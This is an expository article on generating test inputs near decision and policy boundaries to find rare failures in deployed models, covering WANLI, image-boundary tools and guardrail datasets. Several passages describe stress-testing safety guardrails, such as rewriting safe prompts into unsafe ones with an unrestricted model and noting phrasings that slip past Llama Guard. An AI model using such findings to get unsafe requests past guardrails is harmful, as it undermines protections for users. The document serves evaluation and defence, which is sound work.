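# Synthetic Boundary Inputs for Finding Rare Failures in Deployed Models

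## What counts as a rare failure, and why ordinary tests miss it

Synthetic boundary inputs are test cases, written by a generative model, that lie close to the line where the right answer changes. Developers use them to look for rare failures in deployed machine-learning models. People label each input, and the developer compares the deployed model's answer with theirs. Another method is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail.

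Both methods address the difference in scale between testing and deployment. Test sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A behaviour that never appears in testing can therefore still appear in use.

### A filter that reads 10 million messages a day

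Suppose a company runs a filter over 10 million messages a day. The filter must pass every message that reports a medical emergency on to a human responder. If it fails to do this for 5 of every 100,000 messages, it misses about 500 emergencies a day. If the company tests the filter on 1,000 messages drawn at random from the day's traffic, the expected number of misses is 0.05, and about 95 in 100 such tests will show none.

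A clean result here is weaker than it looks. Say that one message in 1,000 reports an emergency, which makes 10,000 emergencies a day. The filter then misses one emergency in 20, which hardly anyone would call rare, and it still handles 99.995 percent of all messages without breaking its rule. A test of 1,000 messages contains about one emergency on average, and more than a third of such tests contain none. A filter that passed on nothing whatsoever would come through those tests without a single failure. (How high the true rate could still be after a clean test is a matter for confidence bounds.)

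A failure here is an output that breaks a stated rule for the system, and a stated labelling procedure is used to decide whether it does. For the filter, the procedure might be two trained readers with written guidelines, plus a third reader for disagreements. The choice of rule and procedure can change the failure count considerably. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) counts every response that an automated judge does not label safe and coherent, so answering a dangerous request with gibberish is a failure, even though the gibberish helps nobody do harm. A judge can also miss failures and reject acceptable outputs, so *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) separates the actual failure from the judgement about it.

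The operational distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile, gives the probability of each input in actual use of the deployed system. The failure rate is the probability that a query drawn from that distribution ends in a failure, so it depends on who uses the model. A filter that misses emergencies written in Portuguese has a much higher failure rate in Lisbon than in Ohio. Zhao therefore argues that any reliability claim has to specify the users and conditions of use.

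People use the word "tail" to mean either the rare inputs in a distribution or the inputs with unusually high risk. These groups can differ, since the filter handles most rare messages correctly, while a fairly common phrase might make it fail every time.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The filter's 500 daily misses could arise in two different ways. In the first, 500 messages a day describe an emergency in some unusual form, such as heavy dialect spelled by ear, and the filter would miss them every time it read them. In the second, the messages are ordinary, but the filter is a language model that picks its answer partly at random, and it has a 1 in 20 chance of missing each of the 10,000 emergency messages.

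Write $P(x)$ for the probability of message $x$ in operation, and $p(x)$ for the probability that the filter fails when it reads $x$, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability. Then

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_x P(x)\,p(x).$$

A rare input has a tiny $P(x)$ and a $p(x)$ close to 1, while a rare output has an ordinary $P(x)$ and a small $p(x)$. The sum is the same in both cases, but the two kinds of failure require different searches. Rerunning old messages will never find a rare input, so the developer has to try new ones. A test that runs each message once can miss a rare output, and a developer who does see one may be unable to reproduce it later.

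Broadwater repeatedly sampled the same safety and security prompts (about 90 in the main comparison) to find rare outputs. A single-sample test can't distinguish a model that always refuses a harmful request from one that refuses when tested but occasionally complies. Models with comparable scores on shallow tests had substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling.

Some of the clearest examples of inputs on which models nearly always fail come from medicine. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on a set of clinical questions. All 34 answered the same question wrongly, 33 of them in a way the study classed as high-risk. Bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain that result.

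*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring how the two sources compare in size. It tested 18 models six times each on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped in families of four close variants, and calculated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each. Averaged over the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions it failed only on some. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all the models, 78 of the 108 attempts at that variant failed, compared with 11 failed attempts at the other three variants combined.

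We can't assume the even split holds for a deployed system's traffic, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a calibration panel had failed. Six tries are also far too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 tries.

Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, studied the same problem using mortgage applications. They asked each question with different versions of the applicant's documents and compared the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to get the next version wrong after an error as after a correct answer; for the other models, the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from consistent false beliefs, not random guessing. The ratios show that errors cluster on particular questions, but they don't establish that false beliefs are the cause. A model with a 50% chance of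 error on half the questions and perfect answers on the rest would produce a ratio of 3 without any fixed beliefs. Only repeated runs on an identical input can cleanly separate the two explanations.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Suppose a red team spends a month on the filter and collects 200 messages that it misses, all emergencies described in rhyming verse. Such messages appear in real traffic about twice a day. Meanwhile, a colleague draws 100,000 messages at random from the log, has people label them, and finds five misses, four of which contain some version of "he won't wake up".

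The red team has found forty times as many failures as the colleague, but repairing everything on the red team's list would prevent only 2 of the 500 daily misses. Repairing the one phrase might prevent around 400, although that estimate rests on only four messages. The colleague can also estimate the failure rate, at about 5 in 100,000. The red team can't, because it would have found the same 200 failures whether the filter missed 500 emergencies a day or 5. On the other hand, the random sample would almost never include a message in verse, so the colleague would not learn about that weakness.

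Software engineers have long distinguished between these tasks. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call the search for bugs debug testing. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs from the distribution expected in use and waits for failures to surface. They compared the two in a mathematical model where the developer fixes every failure that a test reveals, and asked how often the repaired program would still fail. Neither method always produced the more reliable program. For some programs, the method that found more failures produced the less reliable one, because it found trivial problems that seldom occurred in operation.

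Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused trouble, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. The number of bugs found is therefore a poor guide to reliability. *Where World Models Break* (2026), which presents a method for finding inputs on which a model mispredicts how its environment will change, likewise states that its collections of failures do not estimate how common failures are in deployment.

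Very rare failures can still be worth searching for. Frankl and colleagues weigh a bug only by how often it causes failures, not by how serious those failures are. That is reasonable for the emergency filter, where one miss is about as bad as another. In a general-purpose assistant, a single set of working instructions for a poison may matter more than thousands of wrong dates, so a developer has good reason to look for that failure even if it adds almost nothing to the overall failure rate.

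### What "boundary" means

The idea of looking near boundaries comes from ordinary software testing, where boundary-value analysis has been a textbook technique since Myers described it in 1979. The tester sorts inputs that the program should treat alike into partitions, then tests the values at the edges of each one, because programmers are more likely to make mistakes there.

*Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025), a guide to the method taught by an international certification body for testers, uses the example of a login name that must have 6 to 15 characters. Lengths from 0 to 5 are too short, lengths from 6 to 15 are valid, and lengths of 16 or more are too long. The tester tries the lengths where these ranges begin or end, which are 0, 5, 6, 15 and 16. If a programmer rejects names of length "at most 6" where the specification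 requires "less than 6", the program fails only at length 6, so tests at 3, 10 and 40 would miss the error. Of ten wrong ways to write the comparison at the lower limit, testing lengths 5 and 6 exposes eight, and adding 4 and 7 exposes the other two.

The method depends on someone knowing where the partitions lie. Dobslaw, Feldt and Gomes de Oliveira Neto (2022) recount in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* that Myers thought it difficult to give a "cookbook" for this. They also describe the evidence for the method as mixed. An early study found random testing more effective, while later studies found clear benefits from testing at boundaries.

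*Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (Dobslaw, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Feldt, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, distinguishes expected boundaries, which the specification implies, from actual boundaries, which exist in the program as written. A boundary test checks whether they coincide. In the date library of the Julia programming language, for example, the group found that the day after the official latest date still worked.

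A learned model has counterparts to these lines. Its actual boundary is the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) looks for this boundary where an image classifier gives two or more classes nearly equal probability, as it might with a handwritten 5 that could pass for a 6. For the filter, the equivalent inputs are messages it scores as about equally likely to be an emergency or not.

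The expected boundary is the point in the labelling rule or policy where the correct answer changes. Only the company's guidelines can settle whether "My chest has felt tight since lunch, probably nothing" reports an emergency. People also find these boundaries hard. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image moderation under changing policies, human judges could easily make mistakes when a small clause in the policy changed the correct answer. *The Gray Area* (2026) examines cases on which Reddit moderators disagree and reports that models also do worse on these cases.

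Another boundary is the edge of the valid input domain, beyond which an input no longer belongs to the task. Conventional programs can often reject inputs beyond this edge. For example, a square-root function can raise an error when it receives a negative number. But a classifier of animal pictures will return the name of an animal even when it receives a picture of a car. Riccio and Tonella (2022), who give both examples in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore count an input as valid if a human expert can confidently assign it one of the task's labels. By that standard, a row of random characters is not a valid test of the emergency filter, whatever the filter does with it. The standard is awkward near the policy line, where an expert may be unsure how to label a genuine message.

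Failures lie in the region between the model's decision boundary and the policy boundary, where the model classifies an input one way and the policy classifies it the other. If that region is wide, an input in the middle of it can be far from the decision boundary. The model will then be confidently wrong, and a search guided only by the model's uncertainty would miss the input. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns of this problem in content moderation, where a model can be more confident about the posts that people disagree on. Sending human reviewers only the posts the model is uncertain about can then keep them from seeing satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language, which most need a person's judgement.

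A boundary input is close to the line where the correct answer, or the model's answer, changes. An edge case is a valid but unusual input, whether or not it is near a boundary. The emergencies in rhyming verse are edge cases, but they are far from the policy boundary if any reader can see at once that someone needs an ambulance.

Finding boundary inputs for images and text is much harder than finding them for login names. Boundary-value analysis needs ordered inputs, so that each partition has a smallest and a largest member. Hamburg and Roman caution that it does not readily apply when behaviour depends on several variables together. Weißl and colleagues note that a function that adds two integers needs only 25 test combinations, using five values for each integer, whereas an image has a vast number of possible pixel combinations and no clear partitions.

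Text sometimes has exact boundaries, when a formal grammar defines them. *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026) gives the example of an email address that becomes invalid when a second dot follows the first. No formal grammar defines which messages report an emergency. "My mother has stopped breathing" and "My mother has stopped smoking" differ by one word, but only the first reports an emergency, and a paraphrase could replace every word of it and still report the same emergency. The number of changed characters or words is therefore a poor measure of how close a message is to the point where its label should change.

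## Generating inputs near the boundary

Developers use the model's own probabilities or the written policy to find the boundary for messages, because counting changed words won't work. Either way, they choose seeds, locate the boundary, generate new inputs, filter them, remove duplicates, and then pass the rest to people for labelling.

### From one message to three variants

A seed is an existing input that the generator starts from. Suppose the developer of the emergency filter picks this one from the message log: "Dad's asleep on the sofa after his new tablets, so we'll be late tonight." It doesn't report an emergency, and the filter rightly doesn't pass it on. The main argument for using logged messages is that they have the spelling, tone and topics of real users, but the log holds few or no examples of the rarest emergencies.

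A developer can also start from a description of the case. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) presents a set of 91 hard cases for language models. Five PhD researchers wrote blueprints that specified the difficulty each case should contain and the shortcuts a model should not take. Three language models then wrote the cases, which were then screened for realism and redundancy. Blueprints can cover situations that don't appear in any log, but only if somebody has thought of them.

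The next step is to work out what would change the right answer. Suppose the company's guidelines say that someone needs help if nobody can wake them, or if they have taken more than the prescribed dose. The right answer in Dad's case would change if either became true. *BARRED* (2026), a method for training classifiers to enforce custom policies, uses a language model for this analysis. The model splits the policy into dimensions, which for the filter might include the person's condition and the amount of medicine taken. It then lists the values each dimension could take, marks which answers each value is compatible with, and estimates how likely each value is to occur.

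Labelling guidelines also have gaps. *Co-DETECT* (2025) uses clustering and reasoning models to propose edge cases that the guidelines may not cover, and an expert decides which ones to add. A developer without detailed guidelines can instead look for messages that the filter scores near 50 percent. This is quick, but it finds only the model's boundary, which may differ from the policy's.

The developer now asks a language model to move the message towards or across the line while keeping its tone and most of its wording. Three of the results are:

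- "Dad's asleep on the sofa after his new tablets and I can't get him to stir, so we'll be late tonight."
- "Dad's asleep on the sofa after taking the whole box of his new tablets, so we'll be late tonight."
- "Dad's asleep on the sofa after his new tablets and his breathing sounds odd, so we'll be late tonight."

The messages about Dad not stirring and about the whole box are both emergencies under the guidelines. The guidelines don't settle whether the one about his breathing is, and two readers may well disagree. Small edits like these make a failure easy to diagnose, because only the added words could have caused it. They also keep every new message close to an old one, so they would never turn this seed into an emergency in rhyming verse. Looser instructions produce messages that differ more from the seed, but also more messages that no user would send.

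The first step after generation is to discard broken outputs, such as refusals, unchanged copies and messages that mention the instructions. Many methods then keep only the inputs on which the model is least certain, to reduce labelling. Suppose the filter gives the three variants emergency probabilities of 0.45, 0.03 and 0.38, and passes on anything above 0.5, so it misses both emergencies. A developer who keeps only scores between 0.2 and 0.8 would discard the overdose, which scored 0.03 and is the filter's worst mistake. It is safer to also keep every variant whose intended answer differs from the filter's.

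A language model asked for many variants tends to repeat itself, so the developer will also find "he isn't stirring" and "he won't stir". Exact copies are easy to remove, but removing paraphrases requires a similarity score and a cut-off. With boundary inputs, a strict cut-off could treat the harmless seed and the message about Dad not stirring as duplicates, because they have nearly the same words. The developer can avoid this by comparing only messages with the same intended answer.

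The remaining inputs go to the human readers, who shouldn't see which answer each input was meant to have. Generators often produce inputs with a different answer from the intended one, as the next example shows.

### WANLI: using a model's uncertainty

*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) applied these steps to natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a short premise and hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The generator was GPT-3, which is now very old, but the method is still a useful example because the paper gives counts for every stage.

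The seeds came from MultiNLI, an existing collection of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs. A classifier was trained on it for five epochs, or passes through the data, and an example counted as ambiguous if the classifier's confidence in the correct answer varied a lot between epochs. The most ambiguous 25 percent of each class became the seeds.

For each seed, Liu and colleagues found the four examples with the same label that were closest to it in the classifier's internal representation. These neighbours tended to share a pattern of reasoning more than a topic. The researchers then showed GPT-3 the seed and its neighbours, asked for another example of the same kind, and sampled five answers per seed. One seed paired a 5 percent probability that a part is free of defects with a 95 percent chance of a defect. In response, GPT-3 wrote a pair in which 1 percent of the seats were vacant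 and 99 percent were occupied.

They wanted to keep the most ambiguous of the new pairs. But the original measure of ambiguity works only for examples in the training data, and these pairs were new and had no labels. So they ran the saved versions of the classifier on each new pair and calculated what they call the estimated max variability:

$$v(x) = \max_{y}\ \mathrm{sd}\big(p_1(y \mid x),\, p_2(y \mid x),\, \dots,\, p_5(y \mid x)\big)$$

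Here $x$ is the new pair, $y$ is one of the three labels, $p_1(y \mid x)$ to $p_5(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the classifier gave to label $y$ after the first to fifth epochs, and "sd" is the standard deviation. The score is the largest of the three standard deviations, so it is high if the probability of any label varied a lot during training.

The score is a rough substitute for the original measure, with a correlation of 0.527 on 3,928 held-out examples. That accounts for only about 28 percent of the variance, though Liu and colleagues call the correlation high. They kept the higher-scoring half of the pairs, with equal numbers for each intended label.

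| Stage | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Seeds | 98,176 |
| Usable outputs from GPT-3 | 372,404 |
| After removing copies and other broken pairs | 287,241 |
| After the variability filter | 143,619 |
| Reviewed by people | 118,724 |
| Kept in the final dataset | 107,885 |

Two crowdworkers reviewed each pair and could revise it before labelling or discarding it. One vote to discard was enough to remove a pair, but a revision counted only if both workers made one. When neither revised the pair, their labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). If the two labels differed, Liu and colleagues picked one at random. A third opinion would have settled little, because when two of the authors relabelled 80 disputed pairs, they agreed with each other on only 49 percent.

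The reviews also showed that GPT-3's pairs often did not match their intended labels. The seeds and the filtered pairs were balanced across the three labels, yet people labelled only 15 percent of the pairs as contradictions. GPT-3 was poor at imitating contradictions, probably because it was trained mostly on coherent text. Keeping the intended labels would have left the dataset badly mislabelled.

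Generation cost $678. At 12 cents per review and two reviews per pair, the workers' pay comes to about $28,500, or 42 times as much, so it makes sense to generate far more pairs than anyone will label and filter them strictly.

The resulting pairs were difficult for a classifier trained on MultiNLI, which scored 90 percent on MultiNLI's own development set and 65 percent on the WANLI test set. The comparison exaggerates the classifier's weakness somewhat, because Liu and colleagues selected pairs on which a classifier of the same type was unstable. Disputed labels also lower the achievable score, and even a classifier trained on WANLI reached 75 percent.

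Most of the paper concerns training. Models trained on WANLI outperformed models trained on the much larger MultiNLI on all eight outside test sets. They also outperformed models trained on an equally large set of MultiNLI's most ambiguous examples, so generating new pairs had a benefit beyond that of selecting existing ones. However, the WANLI classifier did worse on MultiNLI itself, scoring only 80 percent. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to test each step separately, so it is unknown how much the neighbours or the variability filter contributed.

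### Crossing a policy line on purpose

More recent work on guardrails, the classifiers that screen messages to and from a language model, starts from the policy. For *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) wanted unsafe prompts phrased as people in Taiwan would phrase them. They removed repeated prompts from about 25,000 real conversations with a Taiwanese assistant, which left 21,012, and used automated toxicity scores to select 930 for people to label. Of the prompts with a clear label, only 48 were unsafe and 882 were safe.

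A language model rewrote each of those 882 safe seed prompts to move it from weakly safe to unsafe, producing three candidates per seed. Chu and colleagues chose a model without the usual safety restrictions, since an ordinary one might refuse or cut its answer short. People checked all the candidates and kept the 633 that were unsafe. If every seed yielded three candidates, they kept 24 percent of 2,646.

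Discarding the other 76 percent makes sense for someone who needs unsafe training examples, but a tester would want to look through them first. A rewrite that was supposed to become unsafe but stayed safe may lie just on the safe side of the boundary, where a guardrail is likely to raise false alarms.

Chu and colleagues also trained a guardrail with and without the rewritten prompts, using equal shares of safe and unsafe examples each time. The false positive rate fell from 0.017 to 0.009, and the share of unsafe prompts caught fell from 0.977 to 0.962. On their 665 test prompts, that amounts to four fewer false alarms and two more misses. The training set with the rewrites was more than twice as large, so the comparison can't show that closeness to the boundary caused these changes.

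Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, worked in the opposite direction, turning unsafe examples into safe ones. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, including law, finance and social media. For each rule, a language model with weak safety training wrote examples that broke it, some blatantly and some subtly. They then used another prompt to generate a minimal edit that kept the sensitive subject but gave the text a harmless purpose, such as education, defence or satire. For instance, an offer to sell fake reviews might become a post about how to spot them. They did not allow the edit to add disclaimers, which would have made the safe version easy to recognise.

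For finance, they dropped the pairing and had a model write five malicious and five benign requests directly from each rule. This is simpler, but the benign requests are not matched to particular violations, so they may be far from the boundary.

The dataset has more than 100,000 examples. On the social-media part, the 19 guardrails that Kang and colleagues tested caught 48 percent of the unsafe examples on average, and about 30 percent of what they flagged was safe. Both figures depend on whether the generator followed the prompt, because the prompt determines the label. If an edit meant to make an example safe left its harmful purpose in place, a guardrail that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong.

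The choice of direction depends on which failures matter. Rewriting safe inputs as unsafe ones tests for misses, and the reverse tests for false alarms. The emergency filter breaks its rule only when it misses an emergency, so its developer should spend most of the budget rewriting harmless messages as emergencies.

Without such a plan, test writers can easily neglect one side of the boundary. *EDGEGEN* (2026) generates edge cases for agents that use software tools, such as an airline's booking assistant, and compares ten scenarios chosen by people with ten that it generated. The human set concentrated on requests that the agent should approve, while half of the generated set consisted of requests that the agent should refuse or verify first. In one, a customer wants to cancel and rebook because the flight has supposedly already left, and the agent has to check before it changes anything.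 Ten scenarios are too few to show much about human test writers in general.

### Mixing images until the classifier is undecided

Images allow a more direct search, because an image generator can change a picture by tiny amounts. Weißl and colleagues' tool, Mimicry, uses a StyleGAN, a generator that makes each picture from a latent vector, which is a set of numbers arranged in layers. The early layers control overall shape, the middle ones control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control mostly colour.

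To find a boundary image for the digit 5, Mimicry first generates a 5 and checks that the classifier under test recognises it. It then looks up the classifier's second most probable answer, say 6, generates a 6, and mixes the two latent vectors:

$$w' = \kappa w_0 + (1-\kappa)\,w_g$$

Here $w_0$ is the vector for the 5 and $w_g$ the vector for the 6. The weights $\kappa$ can differ from layer to layer, so the new picture might combine the shape of one digit with the stroke texture of the other. An optimiser adjusts the weights to bring the following quantity as close to zero as possible:

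$$\frac{|\hat{y}_1-\hat{y}_2|}{\hat{y}_1+\hat{y}_2}$$

where $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ are the classifier's probabilities for 5 and 6. If it gives 0.90 and 0.05, the result is 0.89. If it gives 0.48 to each, the result is 0, and the picture is on the boundary. A further objective rewards unfamiliar combinations of weights, so that the search doesn't keep returning to the same solution. The target class can also change along the way if another boundary turns out to be closer. Mimicry needs the classifier's probabilities but no access to its internals.

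Mimicry aims at the runner-up, unlike two older tools, DeepJanus and Sinvad. DeepJanus represents a digit as a drawn path and shifts the points that define it. This works only for images that can be described in such a way, which excludes detailed photographs of animals or vehicles. Sinvad adds random noise to a latent vector and accepts whichever boundary it reaches. Weißl and colleagues gave each tool up to 15,000 classifier predictions per image and tested Mimicry and Sinvad on five datasets and DeepJanus on the three it could handle. About 20 people per dataset then judged ten images from each tool. The table gives the results for four of the datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs, from ten classes).

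| Dataset | Tool | Share that left the original class's boundary | Share in which people saw a valid class | Share in which people saw the original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 0 | 0.965 | 0.460 |
| | Sinvad | 0.01 | 0.790 | 0.360 |
| | DeepJanus | 0.02 | 0.830 | 0.690 |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 0.01 | 0.865 | 0.240 |
| | Sinvad | 0.23 | 0.673 | 0.134 |
| | DeepJanus | 0.28 | 0.790 | 0.328 |
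| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 0 | 0.803 | 0.470 |
| | Sinvad | 0.30 | 0.589 | 0.255 |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 0.07 | 0.711 | 0.188 |
| | Sinvad | 0.59 | 0.707 | 0.243 |

Mimicry stayed on the intended boundary far more reliably than the older tools, especially with photographs. It also came closer to an even split of probabilities on every dataset, although its lead over Sinvad on MNIST was not statistically significant. People recognised a class in 59 to 83 percent of the older tools' images, so the abstract is wrong to describe those images as mainly corrupted or invalid. For the same number of iterations, Mimicry took about 79 seconds on MNIST and 413 on ImageNet, compared with 3 and 8 for Sinvad.

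The ImageNet results show a limit of the whole approach. People saw either of the two mixed classes in only a quarter of Mimicry's ImageNet pictures. When the classifier places a picture halfway between two kinds of fish, a person may not recognize any particular kind, so there is no correct answer to check the classifier's against. Sinvad did slightly better, apparently because it mostly blurs the original picture, which people can still recognize.

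A follow-up from the same group tried to make Mimicry's images more recognisable. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used truncation, which pulls each latent vector $w$ towards the average vector $\bar{w}$:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi(w-\bar w), \qquad 0<\psi\le 1$$

At $\psi = 1$ truncation has no effect, and lower values give more typical images. For each setting, two people looked at up to 25 images that had changed the classifier's answer and judged whether each still showed its original class. On MNIST, the share of valid images rose from 44 percent without truncation to 80 percent at $\psi = 0.6$, then fell to 68 percent at 0.5. The images also became more alike, with the average perceptual distance between them falling from 0.194 to 0.152 at $\psi = 0.6$.

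They also tried lowering $\psi$ separately for each seed, only as far as that seed required. On MNIST this took 161 seeds to produce 15 valid failures, while a fixed $\psi$ of 0.6 took 455 to produce 20. On CIFAR-10 the adaptive version was less efficient, taking 255 seeds to produce 13 valid failures, while a fixed $\psi$ of 0.5 took 118 to produce 16. A simpler search, which lowers $\psi$ without any mixing until the classifier's prediction changes, was the most efficient method on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) but not on the other two datasets. With so few images per setting, all of these rankings are uncertain.

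For rare failures, the trade-off matters more than the best value of $\psi$. Truncation makes more of the tests valid by making them more ordinary, and existing tests already cover ordinary inputs. Merabishvili and colleagues note that language models have similar controls, such as temperature and top-p, but they did not test them. WANLI used a top-p of 0.5, which limited GPT-3 at each step to the most likely words that together made up half of the probability. This probably kept the text fluent, but it must also have excluded a lot of unusual wording.

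### Errors far from the boundary

WANLI's variability filter misses confident mistakes because it selects uncertain inputs. Suppose that after each of five epochs, a model gives an emergency message probabilities of 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.50. The standard deviation is 0.21, so the message would rank highly. The overdose message gets 0.05, 0.04, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.05. Its standard deviation is 0.008, so the filter would discard it even though the model was wrong every time. Mimicry has the same limitation because it looks for even splits.

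In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) instead aimed generation at confident errors, which they defined as wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.65. Starting from errors they had already found, they asked either GPT-3.5 or human participants to explain an error in a way that would also cover similar ones (abstraction) and to suggest a different cause that might produce errors nobody had seen yet (extrapolation). The same person or model then wrote new examples to fit each explanation.

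An abstraction from the overdose message might be that the emergency filter misses overdoses mentioned in passing, which would lead to messages like "Took Mum's heart pills by mistake, what's for dinner?" An extrapolation might be that the filter also misses poisoning the writer hasn't noticed, as in "We've all had headaches since the boiler came on." Neither message is necessarily near the filter's boundary.

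Lippmann and colleagues used the new examples to retrain two older models, BERT and Llama 2 7B, on three classification tasks. They then counted confident errors on test inputs they had altered to provoke mistakes. The examples from GPT-3.5 reduced these errors by about 22 percent, and those from people reduced them by about 16 percent. Correcting the labels of known errors and retraining on those inputs gave a reduction of about 10 percent. GPT-3.5 cost $46, and the 168 participants cost $1,072.

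People did better than GPT-3.5 at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turned a date into a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 missed. On natural language inference, several participants misunderstood the task, and in one test their examples increased confident errors from 1,923 to 2,028.

These results are only indirect evidence that the method finds failures. Lippmann and colleagues measured how much retraining helped but did not report how often the original models failed on the new examples. They also did not separate the effect of extrapolation from that of abstraction, so the improvement may come mostly from more examples of known problems. In tasks with two possible answers, a probability of 0.65 does not indicate high confidence.

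Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, measured an image classifier's failures directly. They used a text-to-image model to generate realistic photographs of a fly and ran the classifier on them. It misclassified the fly as a bee in only 0.0014 percent of the pictures, so they had to generate 1.4 million to collect 20 such errors. They then used a captioning model to describe the misclassified pictures, and used each description as a prompt to generate more pictures.

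One caption mentioned that the fly was on a flower. With that detail in the prompt, the classifier answered "bee" 0.72 percent of the time, nearly 500 times as often as without it, so 2,800 pictures were enough to collect 20 errors. The largest increase was for crayfish, where putting the animal in a net made the classifier about 3,700 times as likely to answer "chainlink fence".

The captions describe when a handful of rare errors happen, and people can test that description on images from other sources. With a different generator, DALL·E 2, none of 30 plain flies were misclassified as bees, but nine of 30 flies on flowers were. Among real photographs from Google, the numbers were zero and two out of 30, which points the same way but is weak evidence on its own.

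### Inputs the generator never writes

A generator can expose a failure only by producing an input that triggers it. Wiles and colleagues give the example of a lawnmower falling from the sky, which appears in ImageNet's training set but would almost never result from a request for a realistic photograph of a lawnmower. Generators also produce some rare things too often. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue in nature, compared with 9 in a sample of 100 generated pictures.

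Generated pictures can also be too easy. The classifier failed on 0.48 percent of the generated flies but on 8 percent of the flies in ImageNet's test set. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator draws conventional pictures. The search can also overlook strong triggers. For Persian cats, it found that a green background made the classifier more likely to answer "snow leopard." When the researchers tried snow themselves, that error was five times as common as with the green background.

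Text generators have similar gaps. In WANLI, 46 percent of place mentions referred to the United States, compared with 26 percent in the human-written MultiNLI. WANLI also had fewer different place names, 22,000 compared with about 163,000 in MultiNLI, a bigger gap than the difference in dataset size would explain. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their policies come mostly from Western institutions and global platforms, so the examples generated from them under-represent the risks of other regions.

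Some gaps concern how people write. When Chu and colleagues tested the guardrail Llama Guard 3 on their Taiwanese prompts, it missed 58 of the 133 unsafe ones. Roughly 69 percent of the misses were mock-innocent questions, a habit of Taiwanese internet forums that looks harmless if read literally. A generator trained on little of this style is unlikely to produce it unprompted, which is a strong reason to take seeds from real local messages.

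Once a developer notices a gap in the inputs, they can fill it by explicitly asking a language model for the missing kind. A current model will write as many emergencies in rhyming verse as the developer requests. But the developer first has to suspect that verse might be a problem, and nothing in the filter's scores or the company's guidelines would lead them to suspect it.

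## Having people check and label the generated inputs

A generated input comes with an intended answer, but that answer may be wrong. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Most image generators make a small change to a labeled picture and reuse its label, on the assumption that it still applies. When a language model rewrites a message, the new text is supposed to fit the label the developer asked for, but in WANLI it often didn't.

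A person has to check whether each generated input is valid, what its correct label is, and whether the filter broke its rule. Suppose the developer of the emergency filter asks for an emergency message and gets "Dad's asleep on the sofa after his new tablets and hasn't moved since the film started," which the filter doesn't pass on. The message is valid because a real user could have sent it. Its correct label is harmless, since sleeping through a film is not an emergency under the guidelines. The filter therefore didn't break its rule, but a script that compared its output with the intended answer would have recorded a miss.

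Readers should choose their label before they see the filter's output, which might sway them. If the deployed model writes free text, the last check takes longer, because someone has to read each response and compare it with the rule.

### How many apparent failures are real

Riccio and Tonella had people check misclassified pictures from five image generators. They used 100 pictures per tool for MNIST and SVHN, all made from the digit 5, and 20 per tool for ImageNet, all made from a pizza (DeepJanus could not handle ImageNet). Two of 220 crowdworkers looked at each picture and either named its class or said that it didn't belong to the task. The researchers dropped every picture that only one of the two considered valid.

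On average across the tools, 96 percent of the remaining pictures were valid on MNIST, 81 percent on SVHN and 88 percent on ImageNet. Of the valid pictures, 79 percent still matched their original label on MNIST, 93 percent on ImageNet and only 38 percent on SVHN.

A tester who trusted the original label, 5, would have reported all 100 of Sinvad's SVHN pictures as failures. The two workers agreed about the validity of 74 pictures and considered 67 of them valid, but only about six still showed a 5. In the others, Sinvad had turned the 5 into a different digit, which the classifier may well have read correctly.

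DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to the pixels, produced valid pictures most reliably, with at least 96 percent valid on every dataset. But its pictures stay close to their seeds, and real cameras rarely produce that kind of noise.

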